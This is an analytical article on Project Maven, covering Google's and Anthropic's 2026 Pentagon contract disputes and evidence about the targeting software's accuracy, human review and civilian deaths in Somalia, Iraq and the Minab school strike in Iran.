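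The contract allows "any lawful government purpose" but says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* notes that the "should not" wording is advisory and that the government can ask Google to adjust its safety settings. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that he reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that prevents a lawful use the government wants (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

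Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the US military and would keep doing so. Publicly, Google said it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Neither statement addresses the employees' point that Google could not check what the military did.

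One DeepMind researcher estimated that about 1,000 people had signed the letter by early May. More than 4,600 had signed the 2018 letter. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers. She also said Google had learned from 2018 and closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists. The first Maven protest had spread from an internal mailing list. The DeepMind researcher said some staff did not know about the new deal or the letter against it.

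Several people left. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's resignation in June. Alex Turner, a research scientist, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Turner recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted beforehand that Google would not cave. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel.

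Other staff at DeepMind's British offices sought a ballot on union recognition. On 12 November two unions asked a government arbitration body to allow one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED story. About 1,000 staff would qualify for membership. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. A recognized union could bargain with Google, but it would have no automatic veto over Pentagon contracts.

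Google has kept one limit in practice. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg show the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google will apparently sell a general-purpose model for networks where the military plans strikes, but will not build the controls for a drone swarm. The 2018 principles made a similar distinction between general and custom tools, and part of that distinction has evidently remained after the pledge ended.

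### Anthropic keeps two restrictions and loses the Pentagon

Anthropic never refused to work on Maven. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude models to classified networks, where Claude became the language model inside the Maven Smart System. Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon had accepted, restricted using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, but did not prevent its use in targeting software that left the decision to a person.

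When the Pentagon and Anthropic renegotiated their contract in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to remove these restrictions and allow "any lawful use", according to CSIS. It argued that companies should not dictate how the military uses their products in wartime. Anthropic refused. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to remove Claude from the products they used for Pentagon work. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

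The Pentagon probably did not consider Claude dangerous in the ordinary sense, since it had put the model on classified networks and allowed months to remove it. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. By that reasoning, the government has grounds to exclude any supplier that keeps the means to enforce a limit on its model. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

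Replacing Claude took some effort. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using other models in classified systems. Palantir's chief technology officer later said that Maven was using models from xAI and OpenAI, along with openly available ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Google also has an agreement for classified work, but when CSIS wrote, it was unclear whether Gemini would run inside the Maven Smart System, which would bring Google back into the project its employees made it leave.

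Accounts conflict over which model Maven used during the Iran war. The Washington Post reported that Claude was powering the system in the first 24 hours, and CSIS wrote months later that Anthropic had powered Maven's language models "to date". But Stanley said Grok, xAI's model, had been working through Maven when US forces struck 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours.

Both models may have been running, since the system can offer several at once. Michael's admission makes it unlikely that Grok handled most of the workload in those first days, and the Pentagon had an obvious interest in showing it could manage without Claude. Stanley put Grok's use at nearly two billion tokens a day. If the two figures cover the same weeks, that is only about a tenth of the Pentagon's total during the air war.

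### How much the refusals changed

Neither refusal seems to have slowed Maven much. Google kept working for nine months after announcing its exit, which gave the Pentagon time to find a replacement. Cukor had to take his plan for a targeting map to another company, which may have delayed him by some months, but there is no public estimate. In 2026 the number of users doubled while the Pentagon was replacing Claude.

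There is better evidence that refusal affects the terms other companies get. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic, and announced limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons much like Anthropic's. After customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's contract mentions the same two uses, but Bullock found its protections weaker than OpenAI's. Anthropic's rivals therefore have contracts with weaker versions of its conditions. OpenAI had already said it supported Anthropic's red lines, however, so it might have asked for something similar anyway.

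Anthropic's refusal also led the Pentagon to avoid depending on one AI company. Michael said it would never again be "single-threaded" with any one model. Now that the Pentagon has several suppliers, the next company to object will have less leverage than Anthropic had. A joint refusal by all the leading companies might be more effective. In February 2026, about 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, but both companies later signed contracts for classified work.

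Nobody can say for certain whether Google's refusal changed Maven itself, because nobody can observe the program with Google still in it. Google might have built Cukor's map sooner and better than Palantir did. Its employees might have gone on protesting and won some say over how the military used it, or the Pentagon might have come to depend on Google as it now depends on Palantir. Google's conduct in 2026 suggests management would have given the Pentagon most of what it wanted. But by then Google had watched a rival build a large business on the work it gave up, and had seen the government punish Anthropic for holding out.

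## Ukraine and the Middle East: whether people still decide and whether strikes became more accurate

The academics who supported Google's protesters in 2018 feared that commanders would come to trust Maven's algorithms and drop human review. Pentagon officials deny that this has happened. They say the Maven Smart System doesn't select or remove targets by itself and human commanders decide on every strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. A Palantir spokesperson said in November 2026 that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Critics reply that the software works so fast that human approval has become a formality.

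The claims about human control and civilian protection need separate tests, since a person can approve every strike and still approve the wrong ones.

### How often the detectors were right

In the best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts, the analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, according to Pentagon data that Manson published in Bloomberg in 2024. Air Force Times repeated the figures and added that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's later book, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan managed 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The first generation of models sometimes scored below 10 percent in unfamiliar terrain. Today's models are probably better,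 but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison.

A detector can be less accurate than an analyst and still find more targets because it scans more video. Suppose 100 trucks appear at random in the drone video, and analysts watch only 15 percent of it, as Work estimated in 2018. If accuracy means the share of trucks recognized in the video viewed, analysts with 84 percent accuracy will find about 13 trucks, while a detector with 60 percent accuracy that scans everything will find 60. The detector will also raise false alarms, which somebody has to check.

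These percentages also measure how accurately objects are labeled, and a correct label can still lead to a bad strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

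If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly found a vehicle, but people then misjudged who was in it. Watching more of the video surely prevents some errant strikes, as Work had argued, but at Barisha the three men might have got home if nobody had noticed them.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's algorithms reached US forces in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, has counted alleged American strikes there since 2007 and compared the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026. Dividing the deaths by the number of strikes gives the deaths per strike.

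| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to the higher toll per strike. One would expect software that finds targets faster to lead to more strikes.

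But looser rules could also explain them. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed these conditions, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without an algorithm. In a report covered by The Intercept (2019), Amnesty International blamed the looser rules for mistaken and fatal attacks, though US Africa Command rejected all its findings.

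The Americans in Somalia may also not have used Maven much, since analysts there soon gave up on the first version. The Airwars comparison starts from the date the software arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. A better baseline would be the months of 2017 between the rule change and Maven's arrival, though it would contain few strikes.

The counts therefore can't show that Maven killed anyone, or rule out that it prevented some deaths while the new rules caused more. But the claim that Maven protects civilians needs evidence, and Shabibi found none that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

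### Ukraine, Iraq and the Red Sea

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American staff used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to the Ukrainians, who did the firing. The Americans called these locations "points of interest" and sent so many that cloud computing for the work cost $1 million a month. Manson writes that the United States sometimes seemed to be "all but punching co-ordinates into the weapons systems themselves". The algorithms had trouble with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

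Under this arrangement, the Americans decided which locations to send, and the Ukrainians decided which of those to hit. The Ukrainians may have had few ways of checking how the Americans had found a location, so even a careful Ukrainian officer was relying partly on an American review he could not see. There is no public count of how many of these locations were wrong.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped to identify the targets. This was the first time the US military had said so publicly about particular strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Bloomberg's newsletter *The AI warfare era* (2024) reported that the algorithms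 also located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea in the same weeks. Moore said the benefit of the algorithms was speed.

One of the strikes in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few meters away. The US military later acknowledged a civilian death and sent his family a condolence letter. Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A CENTCOM spokesperson said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting. The spokesperson then said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

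The second answer makes the first hard to believe. Airwars had read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology used to choose the target. If the military keeps no record of which strikes relied on AI, it can't compare them with the others, and neither can Palantir. Al-Rawi's death doesn't show that an algorithm made a mistake, since the car may have been the intended target. But CENTCOM's answers suggest that the military was not collecting the information needed to tell whether Maven protects civilians.

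### Iran: 13,000 targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that Maven had helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the software identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

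A thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't prove that people reviewed them carelessly. If 50 people had split the list and worked around the clock, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target. They could also have studied many of the targets long before the war. The average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's total, which suggests that the military had prepared many targets in advance. The number of reviewers and the number of targets prepared in advance are not public.

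*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's September investigation into how the military built its target list. According to that summary, an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff far less time to finalize targets than in earlier wars, and they used Maven to cut hours of work to minutes. The summary appeared in a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes further than its text. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said people made the final decisions but AI could turn work of hours or even days "into seconds".

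### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths. Bloomberg reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. American news reports in March gave totals of at least 165 and at least 175. Airwars, which recorded the victims' names and ages, documented more than 100 dead schoolchildren.

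The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* appeared on 23 October 2026. An officer from outside CENTCOM had submitted a report in April. In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", and he later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump said in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that by early July the Pentagon had also not ordered the in-depth intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. One official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

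The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American database still listed the site as a Guard facility, according to Bloomberg findings described in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). By 2017 walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main database, so the US military relied on the wrong information for about seven years even though it had the correct information.

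Several people could still have caught the mistake. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old target data against newer NGA imagery, according to a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer. The databases also contained warnings that information about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

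No specialist in preventing civilian harm looked at the site before the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for this work by about 90 percent. ProPublica reported that CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, though the military refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. According to the Daily Herald, a CENTCOM spokesman denied that only one person had the job but gave no other number.

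Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes, which cited Bloomberg. Some CENTCOM staff had expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so in this case. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

### Errors in the data, the software and the review

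The original error was in the data. Years before anyone put the site on a list for this war, someone failed to update a record, and an analyst's correction went into the wrong system. Better computer vision would not have fixed that by itself, because a detector can correctly identify a building while the database wrongly lists the Revolutionary Guard as its owner.

Whether the software failed depends partly on what it was supposed to do. If Maven treated the database entry as true, its recommendation of the site was predictable. Palantir's reply implies that checking the entry was somebody else's job, but some Maven users thought the software was doing it. That misunderstanding is dangerous even if the program works as designed, because users who believe the software checks a record's age have less reason to check it themselves.

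The reports also conflict about the warnings. CNN's sources described alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven flagged nothing. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a separate program. If they appeared in Maven, the software did warn its users, and the case against it is much weaker. The unpublished inquiry presumably settles this.

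The evidence of failure is strongest for the review. Commanders reportedly knew that some of their intelligence was old and went ahead anyway, although even an eight-year-old image would have shown a playground. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said the military's preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war, not "a blameless mistake", because the law requires all feasible precautions even when nobody means to hit a school. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

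### Whether a person decided

A person apparently approved the Minab strike. David Petraeus, a retired Army general, said in October that he believed so. CNN's account is better evidence, because its sources said senior commanders approved the strikes that relied on outdated intelligence, including this one. If so, the use of Maven at Minab met the Pentagon's usual standard, which is that a human makes the final decision.

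That standard is too low. An approval protects people only if the reviewer has time to check the suggestion and information that could show it to be wrong. Rereading the database entry that produced the suggestion adds almost nothing. At Minab, better information existed, and commanders reportedly chose to do without it. They were in control in the sense that they could have stopped. People gave the order that caused the hurry, though without software like Maven they might not have been able to prepare so many targets so quickly.

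The most direct testimony that human approval can become a formality concerns Lavender, an AI tool used in Gaza. Airwars recounts that an Israeli intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target Lavender suggested and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". No American user of Maven seems to have said anything like this publicly. The closest is the targeting officer who told Manson, as praise, that he needed only 45 seconds per target.

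The Pentagon could measure this. It could publish how often reviewers reject Maven's suggestions. If they rarely do, either the suggestions are excellent or nobody is really checking them, and the military could find out which by slipping known bad targets into an exercise. It could also record which strikes used Maven, so that investigators could compare civilian harm from those strikes with harm from the others.

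The changes since Minab mostly add software. CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes are sensible and might well have saved the children at Minab, since the signs of a school were visible from space. But Maven still can't correct the military's main databases, so an analyst who notices a playground needs a way to get that fact into the right database. The new checks also give staff a better reason to trust Maven to catch stale intelligence, as some already did in February, and staff may look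 less closely at whatever it fails to flag.
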